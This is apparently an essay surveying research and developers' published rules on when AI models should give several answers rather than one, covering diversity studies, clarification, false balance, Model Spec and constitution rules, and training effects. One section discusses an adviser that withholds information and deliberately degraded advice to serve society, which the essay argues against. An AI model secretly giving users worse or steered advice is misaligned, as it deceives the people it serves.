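A list of answers often doesn't show why they differ. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that arranges answers by the choices that lead to them. For the question "Should we fear death?", the first choice might be whether death is total annihilation or a transition to something else. Each option leads to further choices and finally to an answer. Users can go back, choose differently and see which choice separates two answers. Language models generate the map of choices and answers in advance and check its steps against standards that the researchers developed with an expert in the subject.

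Fifteen students tried the interface. Five used ChatGPT to develop a position on a philosophical question, wrote an essay, explored the map and then revised the essay. One reversed their answer, two changed a definition or conclusion, one reorganized the essay around different readings of the question, and one added open questions. Another five gathered material for a poem. Four of them said they had learned something about poetry from the map, but none said they had from ChatGPT.

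The last five participants compared the map with a list. They ranked four ready-made replies to a difficult request, described how an assistant should respond, and then explored a map for the same request. All five revised their descriptions. One noticed that a whole group of bad answers relied on the same questionable assumption, which they hadn't seen from the list of four. Three participants became more confident and two became less confident. One of those two explained that "the fact that I've gotten more clarity makes me less confident."

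Participants always used the map second, after they had already spent time on the question, so another twenty minutes with ChatGPT might also have led them to revise their essays. Most of the evidence is what participants said about the experience, and several disliked the quantity of material. One poet felt "cluttered", and a philosophy student worried about losing sight of the original question. Since participants mostly chose their own questions, the study can't show whether people who use such maps end up with more varied answers.

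### Missing comparisons

None of these experiments measured accuracy, reliance, effort and population diversity together. Those that used questions with right answers tended not to measure diversity, and accuracy can't be measured on creative tasks, which have no right answers. Researchers could measure all four with a question that has several valid answers and some clearly wrong ones, such as how to treat a mild back injury. They could then see whether a list of answers spreads people across the valid ones or leads more people to a wrong one.

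An experiment comparing one answer with several would need at least three groups. One would get the model's most likely answer, another a single answer drawn at random, and the third a list. Without the random group, researchers could not tell whether any added variety came from having a choice or from different people seeing different answers. Shuffling the list for half of the list group would show how many people take whatever comes first. Researchers would also need many people to answer each question to measure diversity across the population.

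Another gap is that none of the experiments here tested whether people who read several positions on, say, the death penalty end up with more varied opinions than people who read one balanced answer. The persuasion experiments described earlier instead varied which side an assistant took or how agreeable it was. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, which argues for assistants that present several personas at once, notes that researchers mostly evaluate such pluralistic systems with automated scores or expert judgements, without testing them on users.

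Nearly all the experiments also lasted a single session, with instructions or payment that encouraged people to read what they were given. At home, someone who finds two assistants tiring can close one, and someone who sees alternatives in every reply may stop reading past the first. A trial over several weeks, in which people could turn the alternatives off, would show how many still used them at the end.

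## When an assistant should offer alternatives

An assistant that never offered alternatives would hide choices that people might want to make for themselves, but offering them in every reply would waste people's time when they ask what 7 times 8 is. Even Kirsten and colleagues, who want models to cover more of the valid answers, accept that users often need a standard answer. They worry about narrowness mainly when someone is learning, exploring or comparing, or when many people keep getting the same few examples. Whether alternatives would help, and what kind, depends largely on why the question has more than one answer.

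### Why a question can have several answers

Some questions have more than one correct answer because their wording is unclear. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) gives the example of who was president of the United States in 2025, which was Joe Biden until 20 January and Donald Trump afterwards. People seldom notice such gaps in their own questions because they often leave out what seems obvious to them (*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, 2026). Researchers can miss the gaps too. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) uses "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" as an example of a question with one correct answer, but the answer is Mexico by population and Argentina by area.

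When a request has only two readings and both answers are short, the assistant can give both. Otherwise a clarifying question may be better. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide whether to ask. The assistant lists what the user might want, simulates their reply to a possible question, and estimates how much better its answer would then be. It asks only if that improvement is worth the user's trouble. So a question can reveal a lot about the user and still not be worth asking, if the assistant would do the same thing whatever they replied.

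Suppose a request has two readings with probabilities of 70% and 30%, a right answer is worth 1, and the effort of replying to a question subtracts 0.1. If the conversation ends after one answer, guessing is worth 0.7 and asking first is worth 0.9. But if the user can correct a wrong guess with the same effort, guessing is worth 0.97, because only 30% of users have to correct it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found the same pattern in their tests, where asking often brought no benefit when corrections took little effort. In a household planning task, their method satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an assistant that always asked. However, a language model simulated the users, and real people may find questions more tiresome.

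In other cases the question is clear but evidence is missing. A car that won't start may have a flat battery, a broken starter motor or no fuel. The assistant should rank these causes and give rough probabilities, so the driver can tell whether one is much more likely than the others. It should also suggest a check that would help distinguish them, such as seeing whether the headlights are dim.

People may also agree on the facts but disagree about values, as they do over assisted dying. Probabilities make no sense here, and the reply should set out the main positions and the reasons for each so that readers can weigh them. For questions of taste, such as what to give for Mother's Day, the reply doesn't need to argue for each option, but the options should differ in ways people care about, unlike a list of five scented candles. Jain and colleagues had 22 people judge whether pairs of replies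 were meaningfully different. When a language model was given the kind of difference that mattered for each type of request, its judgments had a correlation of about 0.9 with the majority's, compared with about 0.8 for embeddings.

Finally, a question can have one answer and several valid methods. To find how many divisors 196 has, a student can list the pairs of whole numbers that multiply to 196. Or they can write it as 2² × 7² and note that each exponent in a divisor can be 0, 1 or 2, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 divisors. An assistant usually needs to work through only one method and describe the other in a sentence, since the student can ask for more.

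Whether an assistant should offer alternatives depends on why its sources disagree. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sets out what assistants should do when the web pages they retrieve conflict. If one person could accept all the answers, the assistant should merge them without presenting them as a debate. For example, buses can be faster than cars in one city and slower in another. If the answers are incompatible because opinions or research results differ, it should summarize the positions neutrally. If a page is out of date, as many counts of known planets outside the solar system are, it should give the newest figure first, and it should disregard pages that are wrong. Of the 458 questions examined, 62 had outdated sources and only 5 had false ones, though the questions weren't a random sample of what people ask.

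Several of these reasons can apply at once, and unclear wording is common. In Kirsten and colleagues' sample of questions to ChatGPT, GPT-4o classed more than three-quarters as underspecified.

### Aims that pull in different directions

The reason for the variety doesn't settle how much of it a reply should contain, because the same question can involve several aims. Dhingra's framework distinguishes four, and names them according to whether variety or sameness is the good or bad outcome for each.

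| Aim | How the aim treats variety in answers | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | Variety is error | Madness |
| Usefulness to the user | Variety is creativity and choice | Magic |
| Fair representation of people | Sameness leaves groups out or stereotypes them | Sin |
| Safety | Sameness is reliability | Heaven |

Someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain needs the same verified facts about drug interactions and the same warnings about dangerous doses as everyone else. They also benefit from hearing about a range of treatments, including therapy as well as medicines. Dhingra proposes that replies agree on the facts but vary in the options they offer.

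This works when different parts of a reply can serve different aims, but sometimes they can't. Leaving out a patient's age and race, for example, avoids stereotypes but can make a diagnosis less accurate. Dhingra's framework identifies such conflicts but includes no method for resolving them. It also treats varied reasoning in mathematics mainly as a source of mistakes, whereas Jain and colleagues count different solution methods as useful variety. Jain and colleagues' view fits the proofs about prime numbers better, if all the methods are sound.

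### A rule for questions with one right answer

When exactly one answer is right, a simple calculation shows what a second answer might add. It is worth showing if

p₂ × r > p₁ × w + c

Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances that the first and second answers are right, r is the chance that the user recognizes the second answer when it is right, and w is the chance that they abandon the first when it is right. The effort of reading, c, is measured as a fraction of the value of a right answer. The left side is what the user gains from the second answer, and the right side is what they lose.

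The table uses invented numbers, with w = 0.05 and c = 0.01 throughout. The fourth column gives the harm of missing the second answer relative to the harm of missing the first, and the left side of the rule is multiplied by this number.

| First answer right | Second answer right | User recognizes the second | Relative harm of missing the second | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.0275 |
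| 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.0425 |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.0025 |
| 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.1015 |

In the first row, the second answer helps the user 8% of the time (0.10 × 0.8) and misleads them 4.25% of the time (0.85 × 0.05), and reading it carries a penalty of 0.01. In the second row, the alternative is so unlikely to be right that offering it mostly gives the user a chance to make a mistake.

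The third row shows how much depends on the user. With these numbers, a second answer is worth showing only if people recognize it more than 52.5% of the time, and they may not. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 people in Britain assessed medical scenarios with the help of an AI model or whatever they would normally use at home. The models mentioned at least one relevant condition in 66 to 73% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of their users' final answers included one. So at most about half of the people who were shown a relevant condition named it.

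They were also bad at filtering out wrong suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. People listed an average of 1.33, and 38.7% of these were correct, only slightly more. This isn't a direct measurement of r, because the models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and people could list several conditions. But it suggests that an r of 0.8 is optimistic for members of the public choosing between diagnoses.

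People with some training may do much better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 medical students, those who used a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who didn't. The trial used different cases, and it doesn't show how the students chose among suggestions. Still, an assistant has reason to offer a doctor alternatives that would only confuse a patient.

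The rule assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate. It leaves out what a user might learn from seeing why two answers differ, and that seeing two answers may prompt the user to look further if both are wrong. Above all, it counts only the user's gains and losses, when other people may be affected too.

### The argument from social effects

Some writers think an assistant should also take account of people other than the user. Millions of users put similar questions to a few assistants and get much the same default answer. That answer serves each of them well, so they have no reason to complain, and a company that relies on users' ratings will see no problem. But nobody tries the other options, and an error in the default can go unnoticed.

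In *Exploration and Persuasion*, Slivkins (2024) describes how a better option can go untried even when people share all their results. Suppose each of two methods for learning vocabulary works the same for every learner. Method A is equally likely to be worth 4 or 8 points, and method B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. The first learner chooses A because its average is higher (6 against 5). If A turns out to be worth 8, all later learners choose it too, and nobody discovers whether B is worth 10.

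An adviser who sees all the results can change this by not revealing everything. It recommends B to the second learner whenever A was worth 4, and just under a third of the time when A was worth 8. A learner who hears "try B" can't tell which case it is, and on average B is then the slightly better bet. The second learner gets about 6 points on average, compared with 6.5 if the adviser had told them what it knew. But if A is worth 8 and the second learner tries B, everyone afterwards can expect 9 points instead of 8. With these numbers, the later learners' total expected gain exceeds the second learner's loss once there are more than about three of them.

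*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a different loss, in the knowledge people share. In the model, people who work something out for themselves learn about their own situation and also add a little to what everyone knows. Good personal advice from AI makes this effort less worthwhile. Each user decides better today, but shared knowledge shrinks and, if the advice is accurate enough, can eventually disappear. Users have no reason to protect shared knowledge because they don't take their own contribution to it into account. Acemoglu and colleagues show that deliberately making the advice less precise could prevent the collapse.

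This result depends on strong conditions. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the collapse happens only if people sharply reduce their own effort once AI meets their immediate needs. The model is also about effort, not the number of answers, and a list of five ready-made options might discourage effort as much as a single one does. A less drastic remedy in the model is to pool people's discoveries better, which always makes people better off without making anybody's advice worse. A related model in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) suggests keeping some variety among the systems themselves, because replacing specialized local systems with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one matter.

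Could such effects justify giving someone a reply they like less? The user's own interests may be enough to justify a less flattering reply, because people sometimes like replies that are bad for them. For example, people preferred chatbots that agreed with them, even though those chatbots made their views more extreme.

The harder case is a reply that is worse for the user and better for others. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relationship among the assistant, its user, its developer and society, which can fail by favouring one of them at another's expense. Secretly giving a user worse advice for society's sake would be such a failure, and so would helping a user to harm others. Slivkins's adviser is easier to defend because the learners know how it makes its recommendations, even though they don't know the results behind them. But they follow it only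 because they expect to do at least as well as they would without advice.

For exploration to benefit others, somebody must also record the outcome. Slivkins assumes that the adviser sees how each choice turned out, as a restaurant review site roughly does. A chat assistant that recommends an unusual career rarely gets feedback on whether the person was happy in it, so that person would bear the risk and others would learn little. In a medical trial, by contrast, researchers record the outcomes and patients consent to take part.

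The argument is therefore strong enough to justify small inconveniences that users can see, such as an extra sentence naming another option. It also supports varying the recommendation from user to user when several options are about equally good, because nobody then gets worse advice. It doesn't justify withholding the answer that is best for the person asking. The argument for variety is stronger for requests for product ideas than for questions about politics, because the evidence that AI makes people's ideas more alike is much better than the evidence that it makes their opinions more alike.

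### False balance and other objections

The most serious objection to offering alternatives is that they can mislead. False balance means presenting an established finding and its rejection as comparably credible. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 people to read news articles about whether vaccines cause autism or about something unrelated. Those who read claims both for and against a link were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

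A similar belief spread in Britain during the controversy over the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. According to The Open University's *MMR and the media*, the share of survey respondents who thought there was equal evidence on both sides rose from 39% in April 2002 to 53% in October, although the evidence overwhelmingly showed that the vaccine was safe. The survey alone can't prove that balanced reporting caused the rise, but Dixon and Clarke's experiment makes it plausible.

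An assistant can reduce the risk of false balance by saying how strong the evidence for each view is and leaving out views that have none. False balance is an objection to lists that don't do this. It would be an objection to every list only if readers ignored what the assistant said about the evidence, and Dixon and Clarke's experiment didn't test whether they do.

Another complaint is that an assistant can use a list to avoid committing to an answer. An adviser who only names ten possible causes of a problem will seldom be wrong or much use. When the evidence favours one answer, the assistant should recommend it, say how confident it is, and then give the alternatives.

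But forcing a model to commit to an answer can also distort its reply. In *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), models told to answer yes or no nearly always did, and on matters of opinion they tended to justify their answer with arguments from only one side. They often avoided a direct answer on abortion and LGBT rights. Avoiding a direct answer is reasonable on abortion, where people's values differ, but would be evasive if someone asked whether the Earth is flat.

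Reading alternatives also burdens the user, and the burden recurs with every reply. A burden of 0.01 is tiny for one reply, but someone who asks 20 questions a day bears it 20 times. People who find most alternatives useless may also stop reading them and miss the rare one that matters. These are reasons to keep the mention short and to leave it out when the rule gives a loss.

The last objection is that whoever writes a list has power over what people consider, because people who choose from a list may feel that they have considered everything. If an assistant lists five ways to fight climate change and all five are technologies, the user may never think of political or economic change. A single recommendation at least looks like one opinion. However, an assistant that gives only one answer also chooses what to leave out, and leaves out more. An assistant that offers a list can make its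 choice easier to question by saying how it picked the options and what kinds it omitted, for example "these are technical measures only".

### Hard cases

An assistant asked for the capital of France should answer only "Paris", because a second answer would be wrong. Israel's capital is less straightforward. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) reprints a prompt in which Cattan and colleagues illustrate misinformation with one source that "correctly" gives Jerusalem and another that incorrectly gives Tel Aviv. Israel's law names Jerusalem as its capital, and its parliament sits there, but most countries keep their embassies in or near Tel Aviv, and Palestinians claim East Jerusalem as the capital of their own state. Jerusalem is still the better answer, so the assistant should give it and add a sentence saying that its status is disputed. South Africa has three capitals,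 so the assistant should name all three and explain what each is for.

The question of whether vaccines cause autism has one answer, which is no. If that answer has a 0.999 chance of being right, and the rule's other numbers stay as in the first row of the table, presenting "yes" as an alternative loses about 0.059. Here the social effects also count against offering alternatives, because children whose parents refuse the vaccine can spread measles. If someone asks why so many people believe in a link, the assistant should explain the history of the claim without endorsing it. Models don't seem to retreat into false balance when users voice doubts. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) looked for this effect, with climate change as its main test, and didn't find it.

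People disagree about whether abortion is morally acceptable, and no answer is accepted by all sides. A good reply explains why some people think a fetus has a right to life, why others give priority to a woman's authority over her own body, and why many think the answer changes as the pregnancy advances. It should present each view as its supporters would. But someone who asks whether abortion is legal at 14 weeks where they live needs one accurate answer, without a survey of moral positions.

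A differential diagnosis offers alternatives by design, because it lists the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. A sudden, severe headache is often harmless, but it can be a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous type of bleeding around the brain. As in the last row of the table, even an unlikely condition belongs on the list if missing it would do much more harm. Many patients won't pick the dangerous condition out of the list, so the reply should begin by advising them to get emergency care. In Bean and colleagues' study, two people described the symptoms of such a haemorrhage in very similar words. One was advised to get emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. Giving users different answers is dangerous when only one answer is safe. The assistant may also need to ask about other symptoms, since 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely began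 with incomplete information.

When someone asks whether to become a nurse or an engineer, nearly all the reasons for offering several answers apply. The assistant doesn't know what they enjoy or can afford, nobody knows what either job will be like in 20 years, and people value security and helping others differently. The assistant should ask about the most important of these before recommending anything. The answers will rule out some careers but probably leave more than one, so a few options with their drawbacks are still useful. Career advice also affects other people more directly than most advice does, because those who follow the same recommendation later compete for the same jobs. Recommending one profession to everyone by default can therefore be bad even for the people who enter it.

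An AI agent, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions, can act on only one plan. It can compare several before it starts, but it shouldn't show the user all of them at every step. Whether it should ask first depends mostly on whether a mistake can be undone. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes an example from OpenAI's guidelines in which a text meant for a user's spouse goes to an ex. In the earlier case, with two readings that were 70% and 30% likely, guessing was worth 0.97 when the user could easily correct a mistake. If a wrong guess also does damage worth 0.5, guessing is worth only 0.82, and asking first is better at 0.9. An agent that is 70% sure which weekend its user means can book a refundable hotel room and mention the assumption, but it should ask before booking a non-refundable one.

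## What developers' published rules ask for

Because one model answers everybody, the companies that build assistants have to decide in advance how it should handle a disputed question or a request for advice. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document describing the behaviour they want. The current edition of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, dates from 29 October 2026, when the company reorganized it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and respect for human agency, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

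### Rules and judgment

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's own system instructions, those of developers who build products on the model, those of users, and finally guidelines. A user-level default changes only if somebody explicitly asks, whereas a hint can be enough to override a guideline. For example, asking a model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the latest edition with the previous one and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

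A developer's instructions can determine how many answers a user gets, because they outrank the user's. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) gives the example of a developer who tells the model to reply with a single haiku, no matter what. If a user then asks for three romantic haikus to choose from, the correct reply is still one haiku. So an assistant that offers only one answer may be following an instruction that the user can't see.

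Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith accept that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but argue that they often fail in situations nobody foresaw. They also worry that a model may generalize badly from a narrow rule. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping. The same reasoning counts against training a model to list alternatives in every reply, since it might learn to avoid committing to an answer. Askell and Carlsmith reject help that is "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt".

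### Opinions, doubts and questions

On topics where people disagree, the 2025 Model Spec told the model to describe the significant positions fairly and to give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and its evidence. The rule didn't settle how much space to give a theory with more evidence than acceptance, such as continental drift in the 1930s.

According to the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), the objectivity rule remains a strong default in the October 2026 edition. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't guess which one they would like. Under a similar safeguard in the 2025 edition, personalization in ChatGPT could never override anything above the level of a guideline. So an assistant that remembers someone supports the Green Party shouldn't slant its account of nuclear power to suit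 them. This would rule out the shifts towards users' politics that *AI Pandering* found.

Anthropic likewise wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to be wary of promoting its own views. On political subjects, Claude should by default be even-handed and generally not volunteer an opinion. On other subjects, the constitution encourages frankness, and it treats giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy as a kind of cowardice. Claude can decline to take sides on assisted dying, for example, but it should still tell a novelist if it finds a chapter dull.

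Both companies want their models to be honest about uncertainty. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the latest Model Spec asks for truthfulness about what the model knows and is uncertain about. The 2025 edition also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking treats hedging as a drawback worth accepting when the model may be wrong. It fits questions with one right answer, but it gives no guidance on questions without one, such as which career to choose.

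According to Mowshowitz, under the new Model Spec the model should respond to an ambiguous request by covering the possible readings if it can, and ask for clarification when needed. Anthropic also wants Claude to ask when something is genuinely ambiguous, but it treats unnecessary questions during simple tasks as a fault. Both approaches are fairly close to the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, but the companies leave the model to estimate whether a question is worth asking.

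### Three requests compared

Applying these principles to three requests shows how much they decide.

| Request | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution | What the model must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should assisted dying be legal? | Describe the main positions, and take a side only if asked to | Give balanced information, and generally don't volunteer a view | Which positions to include and how much space each gets |
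| Do vaccines cause autism? | Answer no, in line with the evidence | Answer no, with the confidence the evidence supports | Whether to explain why some people believe it |
| Which programming language should I learn first? | Help with what the user is trying to achieve, and clarify if needed | Give frank advice suited to the person | Whether to ask first, and whether to mention a second language |

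On the political question, both companies want the reply to present several positions, but they leave more freedom over its content. A reply that presents two views on assisted dying and one that presents five could both be balanced, yet they would give readers different ideas of what the debate is about. If someone presses for the model's own opinion, Claude can politely decline to share it. Users can ask OpenAI's model to argue for one side, which doesn't require the model to believe what it argues.

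For the vaccine question, proportional attention rules out false balance. Users often phrase such questions in a way that assumes the answer, such as "Why do vaccines cause autism?" According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI revised its guidance on false or unsupported premises on 18 August 2026. Questions on which experts are still changing their minds are harder, because the model has to decide whether a question is settled before it can apply the rule for settled questions.

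The documents give the least guidance on the request for a recommendation, although a default answer to this kind of question can steer the most people. If Python suits the user, both "Learn Python" and "Python, or JavaScript if you want to build websites" would comply with the two documents. If the user asks for only one language, both companies' emphasis on following people's wishes favours naming one. Otherwise the choice depends on the tendencies the model acquired in training.

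Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A worked example would help when a user asks for a recommendation and two options are nearly equal. Naming one option or both is acceptable in a single conversation, but a model that learns from examples of only one kind of reply will tend to give that kind to everyone.

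### Other companies' rules

In 2025, Google's guidelines for the Gemini app were similar to OpenAI's on divisive topics, and Gemini was supposed to give several points of view by default and a particular one on request. xAI instead publishes the hidden instructions that its chatbot Grok receives with each conversation. In July 2025 they included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line the same month after Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, then attributed the posts to a separate set of outdated instructions that had been active for about 16 hours. Whichever instructions were responsible, the episode shows that a few lines of text can quickly change what a very large audience reads.

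### Balance in a reply and variety across users

Rules about balance concern the range of views each person sees, not the range of views across the population. If everyone who asks about assisted dying gets the same fair summary of three positions, none of them is shown a fourth position that the summary omits. Under the published rules, this is clearly preferable to giving different people different one-sided replies.

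OpenAI forbids the model to guess people's politics, which also makes replies more alike across users. That loss of variety is worth accepting on political questions, given the evidence that agreeable chatbots push people towards more extreme views. The rule doesn't require recommendations to be as uniform, and people's different circumstances are a good reason to give them different advice. The new Model Spec has several pages on using memories and earlier conversations to understand what a person wants, which could make recommendations more varied.

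Both companies address influence on many people at once. One of OpenAI's red lines in 2025 barred anyone from using its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or to undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged in 2026. This rule is about people who set out to manipulate others. An assistant that honestly recommends Python to a million people isn't manipulating them, so the rule doesn't apply to the convergence that monoculture theory describes.

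Anthropic comes closer to addressing that problem. In Claude's constitution, it notes that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and it lists views becoming more alike among the outcomes to avoid. Claude is supposed to help people reason and weigh evidence for themselves. The concern is about diversity across the population, but the remedy applies within each conversation. The constitution doesn't tell Claude to give different people different recommendations when several are equally good.

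Such a rule would be easy to write for equally good options and harder for unequal ones. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what society should choose "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". A model would be doing this if it recommended Swift to keep the language in use without telling the user why, but not if it chose at random between two languages that suited the user equally well, especially if it mentioned that there were two.

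### Whether models follow the rules

*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from published rules. It turned each statement into test questions and used other models to judge whether the replies complied. Its main standard was modest, requiring only that a company's models satisfy the company's own rules as judged by that company's models. Even so, compliance gaps reached 20%.

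OpenAI's own test, by Guo and Wolfe, covers the whole Model Spec except for images and tasks that a model carries out as an agent. It used 596 prompts to test 225 requirements. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Instant on 82% and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. The newer GPT-5.4 Thinking complied on 87%, but with so few prompts, the difference from GPT-5 Thinking could easily be due to chance.

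Some of the improvement since GPT-4o is unsurprising, because OpenAI trained the older models on earlier versions of the rules. GPT-5 Thinking got the top score, but it was also the grader, though people checked the marking instructions against replies they had labelled by hand. The test has fewer than three prompts per requirement, so it can't reliably measure how well a model follows any single rule, such as the one on objectivity. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts are simple and don't reflect how often each situation arises.

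The test also grades each reply separately, so a company could score 100% without learning how similar its model's answers to different users are. A model that recommended Python to everyone would score the same as one that recommended Python to some users and JavaScript to others, provided each reply was acceptable.

Tests of political balance cover one part of the rules in more detail. In October 2025, OpenAI reported results from about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded with different political slants. A model scored the replies for faults such as stating a personal opinion, covering only one side or amplifying the user's slant. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and emotionally charged questions drew the most biased replies. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed any political bias, but most requests to ChatGPT are not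 about politics, so this figure is a poor measure of bias in its replies to political questions.

Anthropic published a different test the following month, using 1,350 pairs of requests that differed only in their political side, such as requests for an essay favouring the Democrats' health policy and one favouring the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the two sides even-handedly in 94% of pairs by its own grading. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

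A model counts as even-handed in this sense if it writes equally good one-sided essays for two different people, even if neither person sees both sides. Anthropic separately measured how often replies acknowledged opposing arguments, and Sonnet 4.5's did so only 28% of the time. That may be right for someone who asked for a persuasive essay, but a reader who sees "94% even-handed" could easily assume that 94% of the replies were balanced.

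### What the public changed

OpenAI has also asked outsiders what the rules should be. In a project called collective alignment, which it reported in August 2025, about 1,000 people from a range of countries ranked several replies to the same question on a subject where values differ, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec and looked for differences between the two rankings.

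The participants mostly agreed with the existing rules. Where they didn't, OpenAI turned their reasons into proposed changes. It adopted some and put off or rejected others. For example, it declined to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. According to the release notes for 12 September 2025, the project led to several improvements in two chapters of the Model Spec, one on the limits of what a model may do and one on seeking the truth, which contained the rules on objectivity.

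A thousand people are few compared with ChatGPT's users, and OpenAI kept the final decision. Participants also judged which reply to a given question was better, so they had no chance to say whether everyone should get the same one. When people rank replies differently, a company can look for a reply that most of them accept, or it can let the reply vary with the person. The first option suits a single published rulebook, but it turns a range of opinions into one default.

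## Training assistants to offer alternatives

Where the published rules allow either one answer or several, a model's training largely determines which it gives. Post-training mostly rewards single replies, which makes a model's other valid answers rarer. Researchers have tried to make these answers more common again by changing the prompt, the method of sampling tokens, or the training itself.

### Why post-training narrows answers

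In reinforcement learning, a model generates replies, gets a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce those that score well. For questions with a checkable answer, the score is usually 1 for a right reply and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a patient's symptoms fit three diseases, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A model that names the diseases in those proportions is right 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), while one that always names the most likely disease is right 60% of the time. Training therefore favours always giving the same answer, even if the model's original probabilities were accurate.

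Jokes and poems have no single right version, so companies often train on people's ratings instead. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame part of the narrowing on typicality bias, which is raters' tendency to prefer familiar text. They write the score of a reply y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how useful the reply really is, π_ref is the probability the original model assigned to that reply, and ε is noise. If α is above zero, the more predictable of two equally useful replies gets the higher score.

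Training on ratings usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. The ideal trained model then gives each reply a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

For equally useful replies, the exponential part is identical, so training just raises their original probabilities to the power γ, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. If α equals β, the temperature is 0.5, as in the earlier example with programming languages. If α is nine times β and three jokes start with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the first ends up at 99.9%.

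To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct and checked whether the more predictable reply was also rated more helpful. It tended to be, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model they used to measure predictability. But equally correct replies can still differ in clarity, and clear writing may be more predictable, so some of the apparent bias could be a reasonable preference for clarity. The estimates also use the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole reply, so they don't show how much narrowing the bias causes.

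Training on human feedback also does not always make a model's answers less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a study in which this training reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions.

### Asking for a list, or for probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for several replies and the probability of each. In the paper's illustration, five separate requests for a joke about coffee all produce the same joke, while one request for five jokes with their probabilities produces five different ones. The idea is that a model tends to give the most typical response, which is one particular joke when the user asks for one, but a set of different jokes when the user asks for several.

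*Verbalized Sampling* compares this with simpler prompts across several companies' models. Each score in the table is one minus the average embedding similarity, multiplied by 100, so a higher score means more variety.

| What the prompt asked for | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five replies | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five replies with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
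| Reasoning first, then five replies with probabilities | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

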